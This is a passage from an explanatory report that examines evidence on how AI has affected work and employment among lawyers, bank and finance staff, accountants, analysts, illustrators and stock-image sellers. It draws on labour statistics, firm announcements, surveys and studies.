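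A draft that fails this test can still save time. *Parthenon Law* estimates that Harvey's tasks would take a lawyer an average of 12.6 hours each. If three in four AI drafts were useless and the lawyer had to redo that work from scratch, the AI would save time on average only if checking each draft took less than about 3.2 hours. But most failed drafts can probably be repaired, because one model met about 83% of the individual requirements in an independent run.

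### Lawyers' jobs

American legal services employed 1,245,200 people in July 2026, 21,700 (1.8%) more than a year earlier, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics figures in FindLaw. This total includes paralegals and legal secretaries but doesn't count them separately. It would have risen by the same amount if firms had hired 30,000 lawyers and cut 8,300 secretaries, so it is weak evidence of whether support jobs are safe.

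Zhang and colleagues used Census Bureau survey data to count lawyers. In 2024, law firms employed 4.1% more lawyers than expected from the 2010s trend. There was no clear sign that companies were using AI to bring legal work in-house. The share of privately employed lawyers who worked outside the legal industry rose from 28.7% in 2019 to 29.0% in 2024, after a much larger rise earlier in the 2010s. Sectors that adopted AI faster did not hire more in-house lawyers.

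The three researchers suggest that AI isn't yet reliable enough on complex work for companies to drop their outside lawyers. They work for micro1, which makes legal AI benchmarks, but their employment results don't depend on those benchmarks. A bigger limitation is that the employment data end in 2024, before most of the models in this section existed. In-house lawyers could also use AI to take on more work without companies hiring more of them.

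Demand for lawyers has held up too. In 2025, household spending on legal services, adjusted for inflation, was 12.1% above its earlier trend. More people now bring federal cases without a lawyer, but whether this seems to be replacing paid legal work depends on the year the comparison starts. Between fiscal 2022 and 2025, self-represented cases brought by people outside prison grew by 86%, while cases with lawyers on both sides grew by 21%. Measured from 2019, cases with lawyers on both sides fell by 3%.

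The 100 largest American law firms increased their revenue by 13% in 2025, but billable hours rose by only 0.1% in a separate sample of 50 of those firms. Most of the growth therefore seems to have come from higher rates. Billable hours at midsize firms, which charge less, grew by about 5% in the second half of the year. Some clients may have moved routine work to these cheaper firms, but clients were doing this long before generative AI.

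Billing data from large firms don't clearly show that AI is already replacing lawyers' work. If it were, hours should have fallen most in the fields where AI performs best. Large firms did bill fewer hours in 2025 than in 2019 for tax and patent work, where AI scores relatively well, but much of that decline had happened by 2022. Across practice areas, AI scores had a correlation of −0.65 with the change in hours by 2022 and only −0.36 with the change from 2022 to 2025. With so few practice areas, the second correlation could easily be chance.

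### Hiring of new graduates

Hiring of new law graduates fell in 2025, but AI is probably not the main reason. Gray and Taylor (2026), in *Employment for the Class of 2025*, report the figures from the National Association for Law Placement (NALP):

| | Class of 2024 | Class of 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Graduates | 38,937 | 36,206 |
| Graduates with jobs | 35,335 | 32,619 |
| Employment rate | 93.4% | 92.8% |
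| Jobs in private practice | 20,810 | 19,869 |
| Jobs at firms with over 500 lawyers | About 7,130 | 6,588 |
| Federal government jobs, excluding clerkships | 1,099 | 692 |

The number of jobs fell by 7.7%, but the number of graduates also fell, by 7.0%, so the employment rate was still the second highest on record. A record 84.6% of graduates found jobs that require a licence to practise or expect the graduate to get one. The federal hiring freeze and cuts to public interest funding explain a good part of the fall in jobs, and about a third of the fall was at law firms.

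The largest firms hired 7.5% fewer graduates, their first reduction since the Class of 2014. The class was also smaller, so the share of graduates going to these firms barely changed, at about 18% in both years. But the smaller class doesn't fully explain the drop, because firms with many applicants for each place could have hired as many people as before.

The timing also fits poorly with an explanation based on AI. Large firms recruit mostly through summer jobs that they fill about a year ahead, so they would have chosen most of their Class of 2025 recruits in 2023, when GPT-4 was new. NALP (2025) reported that many firms had already cut back on summer hiring for 2024 and 2025. Gray and Taylor say the fall could be a correction after several exceptional years, or a structural shift that generative AI is partly driving.

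Large firms still appear to compete for the graduates they do want, as some raised starting salaries from $225,000 to $235,000 in June 2026. The classes of 2027 and 2028 will be a better test of AI's effect on hiring, because they are larger and firms will have recruited many of these graduates after trying much more capable models.

### Job cuts at Clifford Chance and Baker McKenzie

The clearest examples of law firms linking job cuts to AI involve business services staff, not lawyers. In November 2025, news broke that Clifford Chance, one of London's largest firms, planned to cut about 50 posts and change another 35. Bloomberg Law's *Wake Up Call* (2025) lists finance, human resources and IT among the affected functions. The cuts were roughly a tenth of the firm's 550 business services staff in London, according to City AM's *Clifford Chance AI-driven redundancies hit London business service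 roles*.

The Financial Times reported that Clifford Chance had told staff that greater use of AI and lower demand for some services contributed to its decision to cut about 50 business services posts in London. The firm declined to comment on those points to Legal Cheek (*AI reportedly to blame*, 2025). Its public statement, quoted in Legal IT Insider's *Clifford Chance to cut around 10% of business services roles in London* (2025), mentions new roles, revised teams and some reductions. The firm had also been moving work to cheaper offices in Poland and India, so the 50 posts can't all be counted as losses to AI. Its revenue had just risen by 9%, so financial trouble is an unlikely cause.

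Baker McKenzie, a global firm, was more open about AI when it announced larger cuts in February 2026. It said it had reviewed its business functions with the aim of "rethinking the ways in which we work, including through our use of AI", according to Global Legal Post's *Baker McKenzie cites AI as it prepares to cut business services roles*. The firm did not confirm how many jobs it would cut. Legal Cheek's *Baker McKenzie to cut business services roles as AI use grows* (2026) put the number at roughly 600, Above the Law's *Top 10 Biglaw Firm To Conduct ‘Massive’ Layoff, Leaving Hundreds Jobless* at a little over 700, and RollOnFriday's *100s face axe Baker McKenzie AI reliance grows* at 600 to 1,000. All of them describe the cuts as up to a tenth of the firm's support staff worldwide.

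The affected staff included secretaries, researchers and marketing teams. RollOnFriday's sources said the firm was also cutting jobs in its offshore centres, so moving work to cheaper countries explains less of the cuts here than at Clifford Chance. But recruiters in ABA Journal's *Could BigLaw blame AI for staffing cuts?* doubted that AI alone was responsible. They pointed to inefficiency and large overheads, and one called AI an "accelerant" that had exposed existing inefficiencies. Another firm, Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, had cut about 8% of its business services staff in mid-2025 under what it called a modernisation programme.

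Much of the evidence on legal secretaries comes from announcements like these, and paralegals are even harder to track. Clifford Chance has about 90 paralegals in Newcastle, in an operation it acquired in 2018, according to Legal Business' *Clifford Chance to cut 10% of London business support staff*. A fall in paralegal jobs in London could therefore reflect a move to Newcastle as easily as AI use.

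### Document review before and after language models

Document review is the usual example of junior legal work that AI has taken over. In a large American lawsuit, each side has to give the other its relevant documents but can hold back privileged ones, such as confidential advice from its lawyers. Junior associates used to read the files and emails and mark each one as relevant, irrelevant or privileged.

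Software took over much of this reading before ChatGPT. Lawyers first used keyword searches to reduce the number of documents they had to read. In 2012, in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, a federal judge in New York approved a method in which lawyers label a sample of documents and the software learns from their choices to rank the rest by likely relevance. People then read the highest-ranked documents and a random sample of those the software would discard.

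Lawyers can tell a language model in ordinary words what they are looking for. They first test the instructions on a small set of documents. The model then labels every document and can quote the passage behind each label. Lawyers check the doubtful and possibly privileged documents, along with a sample of the rest.

Suppose a case has 100,000 documents and a person can read 50 an hour:

| Method | What people read | Hours |
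| --- | --- | --- |
| People read everything | 100,000 documents | 2,000 |
| Software learns from examples | 2,000 examples, the 20,000 ranked highest and a sample of 1,500 | 470 |
| Language model follows instructions | 1,000 test documents, 5,000 doubtful or privileged ones and a sample of 1,500 | 150 |

In this invented case, the older software saves 1,530 hours and the language model saves only another 320. Real savings vary, but language models can't spare associates reading they had already stopped doing. Law firms also sent some of that reading to cheaper outside providers. Gray and Taylor note that firms reduced graduate hiring around 2015 in response to new technology and competition from such providers.

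The sample at the end shows roughly how much the software missed. If 15 of the 1,500 discarded documents in the sample are relevant, then about 1% of everything the software discarded is probably relevant too. That may be acceptable for routine emails, but a single privileged letter can damage a case if the other side sees it, so a person should still read privileged letters individually.

How the software presents its results affects how much time a reader saves. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues gave 206 law students AI help with reading legal complaints. Highlighting the important passages cut their time by 30% with no measurable loss of quality. Summaries alone made no difference, perhaps because readers don't trust them enough to skip the original.

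*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* tested a similar approach on debt cases in which the defendant never responded. Reviewers who had an AI assistant with highlights and citations worked faster and more accurately. The researchers had built the assistant themselves. Neither experiment involved the huge document collections found in major lawsuits.

### Can juniors learn without the junior work?

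Many lawyers worry that if AI does the routine work, juniors won't develop the judgment they need later. Bednar and colleagues expected their 2026 trial to show some of this harm. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* describes its four steps:

1. Students wrote a memo explaining a legal rule from five sources. Half of them used Gemini.
2. They all answered six multiple-choice questions without AI, the sources or their memos.
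3. They applied the rule to a client's problem without AI, but could consult their first memo.
4. They all had 20 minutes to revise the second memo with Gemini.

Students who had used AI in the first step understood the rule no less well afterwards, and they wrote better memos in the third step. However, they may have done so because they had better first memos to consult, not because they understood more. The six multiple-choice questions are a better test of what they had learned, but so few questions could easily miss a modest loss.

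Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports that weaker memos improved and stronger ones got worse in the final step. AI may have pulled everyone's work towards the average. Some of the pattern could also be chance, because a memo that scores unusually well the first time will often score lower the next. The trial can't separate these explanations because everyone used AI for the revision.

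Bednar and colleagues warn that skills may still weaken over years of AI use. A trial lasting a few hours can't test that, and it only covers juniors who are there to do the work. If a firm stops hiring juniors because AI can write the first memo, nobody learns from writing it. Clients' hourly fees have traditionally covered part of the cost of training associates. Once clients stop paying for routine work, the firm has to bear that cost itself, and a competitor may hire the associate as soon as training ends. Each firm therefore has a reason to leave training to others.

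On the other hand, routine work was never an efficient way to train lawyers. An associate who marks emails for 2,000 hours probably learns far less in the second thousand than in the first. Juniors who do less routine work could attend more client meetings or negotiations, if partners take them along. GPT-4 also helped weaker students most in the first trial, so new associates might become useful sooner. Associates often take eight years or more to become partners, so firms may not find out until the 2030s whether the ones they hire now have learned enough.

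## What has AI done to work and jobs in finance?

In May 2025, JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, told investors that it expected to need about 10% fewer people in operations over the next five years. Operations staff process payments, settle trades and open accounts. A year later the bank employed 1% more people in total, partly because it had hired more bankers and advisers. Employment can rise in some jobs and fall in others at the same bank, so the evidence is easier to follow one job at a time.

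### Customer service, operations and compliance

In customer service, AI answers routine questions and leaves staff with complaints, complicated products and customers in distress. Bank of America says its assistant, Erica, has had more than three billion interactions with customers, Sisodia reports. That count is a poor measure of the work saved, since many people who ask an app for their balance would never have phoned. Barclays uses generative AI to summarise calls that staff still answer, and in about four months it summarised more than eight million, according to Dong's *全球大行正“达成共识”*, a Chinese summary of Bloomberg reporting.

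In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs because a new voice bot was answering calls. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank reversed the cuts, apologised and admitted that the jobs had not been redundant.

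Even the bank's own figure of 2,000 calls a week did little to justify 45 redundancies. That is about nine calls per person per working day. If one person can take 40 calls a day, the bot saved the work of ten people. A person can take fewer complicated calls in a day, but those are the calls a bot is least likely to settle.

BNY, a bank that holds and transfers securities for other institutions, has used OpenAI's technology to build what it calls digital employees. Each has a name, a defined role and its own access controls. Toulon (2026), in *AI’s impact on operations has been brutally efficient*, gives the example of checking a payment's recipient and destination. BNY's chief data and AI officer says that staff now train the software to do the first pass of certain tasks instead of doing it themselves. People presumably still sort out the payments that fail the check. In October 2027,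 British, EU and Swiss markets will halve the time for settling a trade to one day, which will leave less time to fix errors. Toulon thinks this could help hiring at first but will favour AI in the long run.

Compliance teams check customers' identities and investigate payments that may involve money laundering. Traditional software flags payments by fixed rules, and most of its alerts are false. HSBC and Google say an AI system they developed together finds two to four times as much suspicious activity with 60% fewer alerts. Investigators still decide what to report to the authorities. Their workload probably falls by less than 60%, because many false alerts are quick to dismiss and a larger share of the remaining alerts is real.

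### Human and automated underwriting

Underwriters decide whether to lend to someone or insure them, and at what price. *Rise of the Machines*, by Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, reports an experiment in which loan applications at a car lender were randomly assigned to human underwriters or an algorithm. The algorithm's loans were 10.2% more profitable and had a 6.8% lower default rate. Its advantage was largest for risky and complex loans, which most people would expect to need human judgment. The researchers suggest that underwriters struggle to weigh so much information, and that their incentives can conflict with the lender's.

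This is better evidence than most comparisons of people and software, because random assignment gave both similar applicants. But it covers only one fairly standard product at one lender. A loan to a family business may depend on what a banker has learned about the owner over years, and software can't use that knowledge unless somebody records it. AI can also speed up lending decisions without making them. Wells Fargo says it has used AI to respond faster on underwriting, according to McMurray in *Wells Fargo is "immensely bullish" on AI... kind of*.

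*Transforming Underwriting in the Life Insurance Industry* (Maier et al., 2019) describes a model that the American life insurer MassMutual uses to estimate applicants' risk of dying. The researchers, who worked for MassMutual, found that it did 6% better than traditional underwriting, measured by claims. Human underwriters can still take cases for which the model has little data, such as rare illnesses. The study did not measure how many underwriters the company needed afterwards.

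### Accountants

Accounting software with generative AI classifies transactions, reconciles accounts and records accruals (income and costs that belong to a period before any cash moves). Choi and Xie (2025), in *Human + AI in Accounting*, studied one such product in partnership with its maker. They surveyed 277 accountants and analysed hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and mid-sized firms.

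Accountants who used AI supported 55% more clients a week. They also moved about 8.5% of their time from data entry to tasks such as talking to clients and checking quality. CFO Dive reports that the monthly accounts were ready 7.5 days sooner.

The first two results are hard to reconcile if AI affects only data entry. An accountant who has 55% more clients and spends as long as before on the rest of each client's work needs 55% more time for that work. An extra 8.5% of the week is enough only if the work originally took about 15.5% of the week, since 15.5% × 1.55 is about 24%. Accountants may also have spent less time on the other work for each client. Or those with many clients may have been more likely to adopt AI, in which case the software caused only part of the 55%.

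The sample also favours people who like the product. Almost all the surveyed accountants either worked for a partner firm or used its software, according to the blog post *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025).

Experienced accountants gained more from AI than juniors did. According to Stanford GSB, they stepped in when the software's confidence was low, while juniors were more likely to accept answers it had flagged as uncertain. In the first trial with law students, by contrast, GPT-4 helped the weaker students most. AI's wording can improve a law student's clumsy memo, but an accountant has to know which transactions look wrong.

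Choi and Xie conclude that AI can augment accounting work without displacing accountants. Their evidence for augmentation is stronger than their evidence against displacement. If each accountant can support 55% more clients, a firm whose clients stay the same needs about a third fewer accountants. Their trial ran from November 2024 to March 2025, and its registration lists staff retention as a planned outcome. Retention would be closer to a measure of employment, but it would miss a firm that keeps all its staff and stops hiring.

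### Stock analysts and financial advisers

Stock analysts predict companies' earnings and share prices. In *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine* (2024), Cao, Jiang and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on company disclosures and on industry and economic data. Its forecasts beat human analysts' a little more than half the time. The model did best when there was a lot of clear information to process, while analysts did best with companies that were in financial distress or whose value lies in things like brands and research. Adding the analysts' forecasts to the model's improved the results and avoided many of the worst errors.

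*Human versus Machine* (Coleman, Merkley and Pacelli, 2022) compared recommendations from ordinary analysts with those from firms that largely automate their research. The automated firms recommended buying less often, and the shares they recommended performed better. Part of their advantage came from fewer conflicts of interest. An analyst at an investment bank may not want to offend a company that could become a client, and a better forecasting model would not remove that pressure.

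Evidence on language models is thinner. A widely discussed University of Chicago working paper, since withdrawn, reported that GPT-4 predicted the direction of companies' earnings better than analysts did. Sisodia explains that its researchers withdrew it after one of them found problems replicating the results.

In *Generative AI for Analysts*, Xue, Zhang and Zhu (2025) studied what happened when analysts got an AI assistant. In December 2023 the data company FactSet added a generative AI tool, Mercury, to its existing subscriptions at no extra cost. The researchers compared reports that cited FactSet with reports that didn't, before and after the change. Their sample has 46,853 pairs of a report and a company it covers, from 413 teams of analysts at 21 brokerages.

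After Mercury arrived, reports citing FactSet drew on 26% more sources, covered 24% more topics and used 21% more analytical methods. They were also more likely to appear within three days of a company's earnings announcement. But their earnings forecasts became less accurate relative to those of other analysts. The decline was concentrated among analysts who had complex portfolios or small teams, or who revised forecasts for several companies on the same day.

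Xue and colleagues argue that the analysts had more information than they could process. To test this, they trained a model to forecast earnings from the same information. The model was slightly more accurate than the analysts on average. Its accuracy didn't fall after Mercury's introduction, so the information itself probably didn't get worse.

The researchers could see which reports cited FactSet but not which analysts used Mercury. The share of reports citing FactSet rose from about 25% to nearly 50%, so the later reports may come from a different mix of analysts. The results held when they reweighted the two groups to make them more alike, and similar tests with three other data companies found no change.

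An employer could conclude from this study that it needs more analysts or fewer. If analysts cover too many companies to give each enough attention, a brokerage could hire more analysts so that each covers fewer companies. It could also use the model to make the forecasts and keep fewer analysts to question executives and talk to investors.

Financial advisers have more contact with clients, and AI mostly takes over the work around that contact, such as finding research and writing up meetings. Sisodia cites research by Eisfeldt and Schubert that found lower exposure to AI in finance jobs with a large interpersonal component. JPMorgan Chase's hiring fits this finding, as the bank attributes part of its higher costs to growing teams of private banking advisers in its *Form 8-K* (2026), a report to regulators. But its clients' assets had grown by 19% in a year, so it had reason to hire advisers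 with or without AI.

### What banks have said and done about staff numbers

Banks' statements about AI and jobs mix long-term targets, posts they leave unfilled and actual cuts. Total staff numbers are a useful check on all of these:

| Bank | Earlier total | Later total | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JPMorgan Chase | 317,160 (June 2025) | 320,560 (June 2026) | +1.1% |
| Citigroup | About 226,000 (end of 2025) | 219,000 (mid-2026) | −3.1% |
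| Goldman Sachs | About 48,300 (September 2025) | 47,500 (September 2026) | −1.7% |

Marianne Lake, who then ran JPMorgan's consumer bank, called the 10% forecast for operations conservative. In JPMorgan Chase's annual letter, the bank's chief operating officer accepted that some jobs will have fewer people but wrote that "the goal is not fewer headcount". DBS, Singapore's largest bank, said in February 2025 that it expected AI to reduce its need for contract and temporary staff by about 4,000 over three years. It then had 8,000 to 9,000 such workers and about 41,000 staff in all. It planned to let contracts end rather than dismiss anyone, and said permanent staff would not be affected.

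Standard Chartered, a London-based bank with about 80,000 staff, drew anger in 2026 when its chief executive, Bill Winters, spoke of replacing "lower-value human capital" with investment. He later apologised. The bank was also finishing a cost-cutting programme, Fit for Growth, on which it had spent $377 million that year, according to Butcher's *Only Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan, Morgan Stanley and Nomura didn't mention cost cuts in Q4*. The programme started in 2024, so AI can't account for all of the bank's job losses.

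Crosman (2026) reports in *AI is starting to replace humans in operations, analyst jobs* that banks are freezing hiring in some areas as they introduce AI. JPMorgan's finance chief has told managers to "resist headcount growth where possible". Dong reports that a partner at the consultancy McKinsey said banks were cutting their intake of junior analysts by up to two-thirds. The two-thirds figure may apply to only one bank, and McKinsey has a commercial interest because it sells advice on AI. Bank of America was still taking on 2,000 new full-time staff and 2,000 summer interns in June 2026, though it aimed to keep its total headcount flat.

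A single quarter's change in headcount can easily be misleading. Goldman Sachs gained 1,300 people in the third quarter of 2026, which it attributed to new graduates arriving, but still had 800 fewer than a year earlier, according to Butcher in *Goldman Sachs cut some jobs last week. It's that time of year*. The bank also dismisses 3% to 4% of its staff each year for reasons unrelated to AI.

Goldman Sachs's finance chief has said that growth should require less spending on staff than in the past. But Butcher explains in *Goldman Sachs euphemistically explained yesterday why banking careers aren't what they used to be* that the finance chief's examples were businesses such as lending to hedge funds. These can grow quickly with few extra people because they mainly need the bank's money.

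Large American banks shed more than 10,000 jobs in the second quarter of 2026, the biggest reduction in at least six years, according to Gestión's *Se registra mayor recorte de personal bancario en años* (2026). Citigroup accounted for about 5,000 of them, People Matters reports.

Citigroup's cuts closely match its plan from early 2024. The bank expected its staff to fall from about 240,000 to 180,000 by the end of 2026, including 40,000 who would leave when it listed its Mexican retail bank on the stock market (ThinkAdvisor, 2026). Excluding those 40,000, it had about 186,000 people at the start of 2026, 6,000 more than its target. It cut 7,000 in the next six months.

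AI may have made the target easier to reach, but it isn't needed to explain the size of the cuts. Citigroup had hired thousands of people to fix its risk controls after regulators issued an order against it in 2020, and that work is now ending. The bank cites both causes. Outsiders can't easily separate them, as Butcher acknowledges in *This could be good news for Citi people worried about imminently losing their jobs*, because the cuts have fallen on regulatory reporting, compliance and identity checks, where AI is also improving.

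Wells Fargo's staff fell by 8% in the year to September 2026. Its chief executive, Charlie Scharf, has called AI "extremely significant" for headcount, but the bank had been shrinking since 2020, before generative AI was much use to it. Barclays is cutting 5,000 jobs, mostly in support functions. The timing may be partly due to employment law, because British courts will be able to award unlimited compensation for unfair dismissal from January 2027. Butcher reports in *Banks in London are planning rolling job cuts between now and Christmas* that lawyers have seen a sharp rise in financial job cuts before the deadline.

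*The biggest AI spenders are hiring more, too* (Crosman, 2026) reports that the companies that use AI most are generally also recruiting more people, which is evidence against a simple link between AI and job cuts. This doesn't show that AI creates jobs, since growing companies can afford both AI and more staff.

By Bureau of Labor Statistics figures, the number of American bank tellers fell from about 560,000 in 2010 to about 350,000 in 2023, as customers switched to banking on phones and websites. Over roughly the same period, the number of accountants and auditors rose from about 1.2 million to nearly 1.6 million, and the number of personal financial advisers grew by more than half. Most of these changes happened before language models could have had much effect, but they suggest that technology can remove a large share of the jobs in one financial occupation while others grow.

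### Why finance talks more openly about automation

Bank executives are more willing than doctors or lawyers to talk about needing fewer people, and job advertisements in finance also use more automation language. One explanation is that banks can measure their output. They know how many calls they answer, how many payments they process and which borrowers default, so they can quantify what AI saves.

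Measurement can't be the main reason. Law firms record their lawyers' time in minutes, and the Swedish breast screening trial counted every reading, yet lawyers and doctors both mostly describe AI as an assistant. Commonwealth Bank also had a number, but it still misjudged how many people it needed.

A better explanation is that people in finance have long worked with automated decisions and have little reason to avoid the word "automated". Lenders have used credit scores for decades, and the American mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac introduced automated underwriting in 1995. Radiologists and lawyers also had older software, but it mostly flagged things for a person to read, whereas a bank's software could approve a loan. Popa and colleagues describe the language of assistance in finance as rising after 2022, which fits the idea that finance's automation vocabulary is older than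 ChatGPT.

Investors also give banks a reason to be open about cutting jobs because of AI. Bank of America, Société Générale and Commerzbank have built AI savings into their plans, which gives investors a figure to hold them to, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Stop Counting AI Hours and Start Counting Returns* (2026). Law firms are mostly partnerships and many American hospitals are non-profit, so they have no shareholders to answer to. But Baker McKenzie, a law firm, cited AI when it cut support staff, so employers can be open about such cuts without pressure from shareholders.

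Finance executives can be guarded about job cuts even when addressing investors. Wells Fargo chief executive Charlie Scharf said in December 2025 that most of his peers were reluctant to talk about AI and headcount, and JPMorgan played down job cuts in a letter to shareholders. Employees, unions and politicians also read these statements, which gives executives a reason to promise savings without naming the jobs they will come from.

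## What has AI done to work and jobs in design?

Banks publish their staff numbers, so outsiders can at least see whether a bank is shrinking. Design has no comparable figure, because many designers work for clients rather than employers. The mix varies by field:

| Field | What people make | How they usually work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Graphic design | Logos, packaging, adverts, page layouts | Mostly as employees, with a large freelance minority |
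| Illustration | Pictures for books, magazines and games | Mostly freelance |
| Stock images | Photographs and pictures that any buyer can license | As independent sellers, for a share of each sale |
| Product and interface design | Physical goods, or the screens of apps and websites | Mostly as employees |

The United States had about 290,000 graphic design jobs in 2018 and about 265,000 in 2023, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The entire decline had happened by 2020, two years before image generators such as Midjourney and DALL-E 2 came out, so AI can't have caused it. About a fifth of graphic designers were self-employed.

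In a more recent count of a much wider group, *Creative Industries Have Been Eviscerated by AI, Data Shows* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that American creative and media employment has fallen by 200,000 since ChatGPT's release. The timing alone doesn't show that AI was the cause, and the figure includes many media workers who don't design anything.

### Why lost commissions don't appear as layoffs

A publisher that hires freelance illustrators doesn't lay anyone off when it starts making some of its book covers with an image generator. The illustrators may not know they lost work to AI, because a client who stops calling might also have found somebody cheaper or cancelled the project.

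Staff jobs also change more slowly. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* notes that employment contracts are rigid and most jobs include tasks, such as meetings and dealing with clients, that AI can't yet take over completely. Employment statistics may therefore miss the early effects of AI. Online freelance marketplaces are a better place to look because they record each piece of work separately.

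### Freelance marketplaces after 2022

*The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) uses the work histories of about 81,000 Upwork freelancers from January 2022 to April 2023. It compares freelancers who offered design, image and art services with those in less affected occupations, before and after DALL-E 2 and Midjourney came out. After the release, the designers and artists got 2.1% fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2% less, relative to the comparison group.

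The average freelancer in the data earned only about $200 a month on Upwork, so a 5.2% loss is about $10. The true effect may have been larger, because the data include only profiles still active in April 2023 and so leave out designers who had already closed their accounts. However, *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026), which is about freelancers in Kenya, mentions earlier research on Upwork that found no effect on image work, presumably because image generators could do so little at the time.

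Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2024) found in *Who Is AI Replacing?* that job postings for image work on a large global freelancing platform fell by 17% after image generators arrived. The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs* reports that this category includes graphic design and that a crisis in the games industry may have contributed to the fall.

A 17% fall in postings and a 2.1% fall in jobs per freelancer can both be right if some freelancers left the market. For example, if 50 designers share 100 jobs, they get two each. If 17 jobs disappear and eight designers leave, the remaining 42 still get almost two each. But departures can't have offset the whole loss, because Demirci and colleagues also found that competition among freelancers increased.

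Hui and colleagues found suggestive evidence that top freelancers lost more than others, perhaps because AI narrows the gap in quality between them and cheaper competitors. INFORMS's *Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work*, a summary from the journal's publisher, reports that each extra 1% of past earnings went with an additional 1.7% fall in monthly income. That can't be right as a general rule, because someone who had earned 10% more than a colleague would lose an additional 17% or so of their income, which is hard to reconcile with an average loss of 5.2%.

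These results come from AI tools that are now outdated, and they cover an unusual part of the labour market. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of the research, warns that online marketplaces mostly handle short contracts with individuals and leave out teams and firms. Short contracts may also be the easiest for AI to replace. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) cites a study by Teutloff and colleagues in which demand for work that AI can substitute for, such as writing and translation, fell most for short-term jobs. If design follows the same pattern, short jobs such as a one-off banner are more at risk than long ones such as a year's work on a company's brand.

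### A stock image market lets AI in

Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, studied one of the largest stock image platforms. In December 2022 the platform announced that sellers could offer AI images if they labelled them, and the policy took effect six months later. It did not allow AI images that feature real brands, so Goldberg and Lam could compare about 1,450 ordinary search terms, such as "tennis ball", with 395 brand names.

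The table gives the changes for ordinary search terms relative to brand names. The 2025 figures are the draft's regression results converted to percentages. The 2026 figures come from a summary of the revised study in the Ryan Institute on Complexity's *AI & Innovation Speaker Series* (2026).

| Monthly outcome | 2025 draft | 2026 revision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New images | +119% | +136% |
| New images made without AI | −20% | −15% |
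| Active sellers | +89% | +47% |
| Active sellers of images made without AI | −22% | −29% |
| Total sales | +48% | +82% |
| Sales of images made without AI | −32% | −28% |

In the revised figures, a market that used to sell 100 images now sells about 182, of which 72 are made without AI and 110 with it. Compared with the earlier version, the revision shows more non-AI sellers leaving but a smaller fall in sales of non-AI images. A change of data or method could explain both differences, so the two versions don't show whether the effect is growing.

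Sellers who carried on without AI seem to have worked harder for the same result. On average, each uploaded about 20% more images but sold roughly as many as before, since the group's total sales fell by about the same proportion as the number of sellers. Some of the increase in uploads could be due to occasional sellers leaving first. In the 2025 figures, sales per seller are down by about 12%.

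The 29% fall would include a photographer who switched entirely to AI images, so it doesn't mean that 29% of sellers lost their livelihood. In the 2025 draft, the number of sellers without AI had already dropped by 16% in the six months between the policy's announcement and its start. AI images on the platform can't have taken those sellers' customers yet, but the sellers may have expected to lose out or objected to the policy.

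Buyers gained more choice at the same prices, since the platform charges the same for every image. Quality rose by 10%, as measured by a model that uses an image's content to predict how likely it is to sell. Goldberg and Lam couldn't fully measure how much buyers benefited, but they found signs that the influx of AI images made good human-made ones harder to find.

Human creators kept more of the market for pictures of people. In the 2025 draft, production without AI fell by about 17% in markets where most images show people and 23% in the others. A picture of a recognisable person needs that person's consent, which a photographer can get from a model, but someone selling AI images may struggle to show that an invented face doesn't resemble anyone. Small niche markets, by contrast, switched almost completely to AI.

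Something similar happened on Pixiv, a site for anime and manga art. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* finds that after a major image generator launched, illustrators who didn't mainly use AI posted less, and their pictures got fewer bookmarks. Comic artists' output changed less. A comic needs the same character to look the same in every panel, and early generators were bad at this. Better models have probably left comic artists less protected.

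### Who says they have lost work

Surveys are more recent than the marketplace studies. In the Association of Illustrators' 2026 survey, 46% of 549 British illustrators said they had lost work because a client chose generative AI, up from 32% in 2025. The Chinese newspaper report 新京报's *AI冲击插画行业，英国近半数受访者曾因此失去工作机会* (2026) gives the details:

- More than half said their income from illustration had fallen in the past 12 months, and 22% of these said it had fallen by more than half.
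- 31% faced pressure to accept lower fees, and 27% had shorter deadlines.
- 62% had received AI images in a client's brief or mood board.
- 36% had been asked to copy, alter or redraw an AI image.

Among those who knew they had lost work to AI and could estimate the cost, four in ten put it at £5,000 or more over the year. The association says that a weak economy and tight creative budgets also contributed.

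The respondents may not be typical, because illustrators who had lost work had more reason to reply than those who hadn't. The invitation, the Association of Illustrators' *AI and the Future of Illustration*, opened by listing reduced fees, shorter deadlines and unauthorised use of illustrators' work, and said the association wanted decision-makers to understand what was happening. Among respondents who identified as part of a marginalised group, 60% reported lost work, compared with 36% of the rest. Since the figure for all respondents was 46%, about four in ten must have put themselves in that group.

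The rise from 32% to 46% is the best sign that the effect on illustrators has grown. But the association's report also drew on a 2025 survey of 5,000 people, and if the 32% comes from that survey, the two figures may come from rather different groups.

Other surveys give lower figures. Of the illustrators in the Society of Authors, 37% said AI had reduced their earnings and 26% reported cancelled or redirected commissions, according to Publishers Weekly's *U.K. Creative Industries Call for an AI Regulatory Framework*. In Japan, a survey of creative workers, not only illustrators, found that about 12% had lost income to AI, according to the news summary *One in ten Japanese creatives loses income to generative AI* (2026).

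A single percentage can give a misleading picture of how AI has affected photographers. Videomaker's *Survey shows that 58% of photographers have lost commissioned work* reports that 58% of respondents in both 2025 and 2026 had lost commissions to AI, but the average loss rose from about £14,400 to £34,900. About 600 of the Association of Photographers' 3,000 members replied. Yet respondents' income also rose by 10% in a year, according to PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026). Some may have replaced the lost work with better-paid jobs, or a few very large losses may have pulled up the average.

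### Better work, or more of the same?

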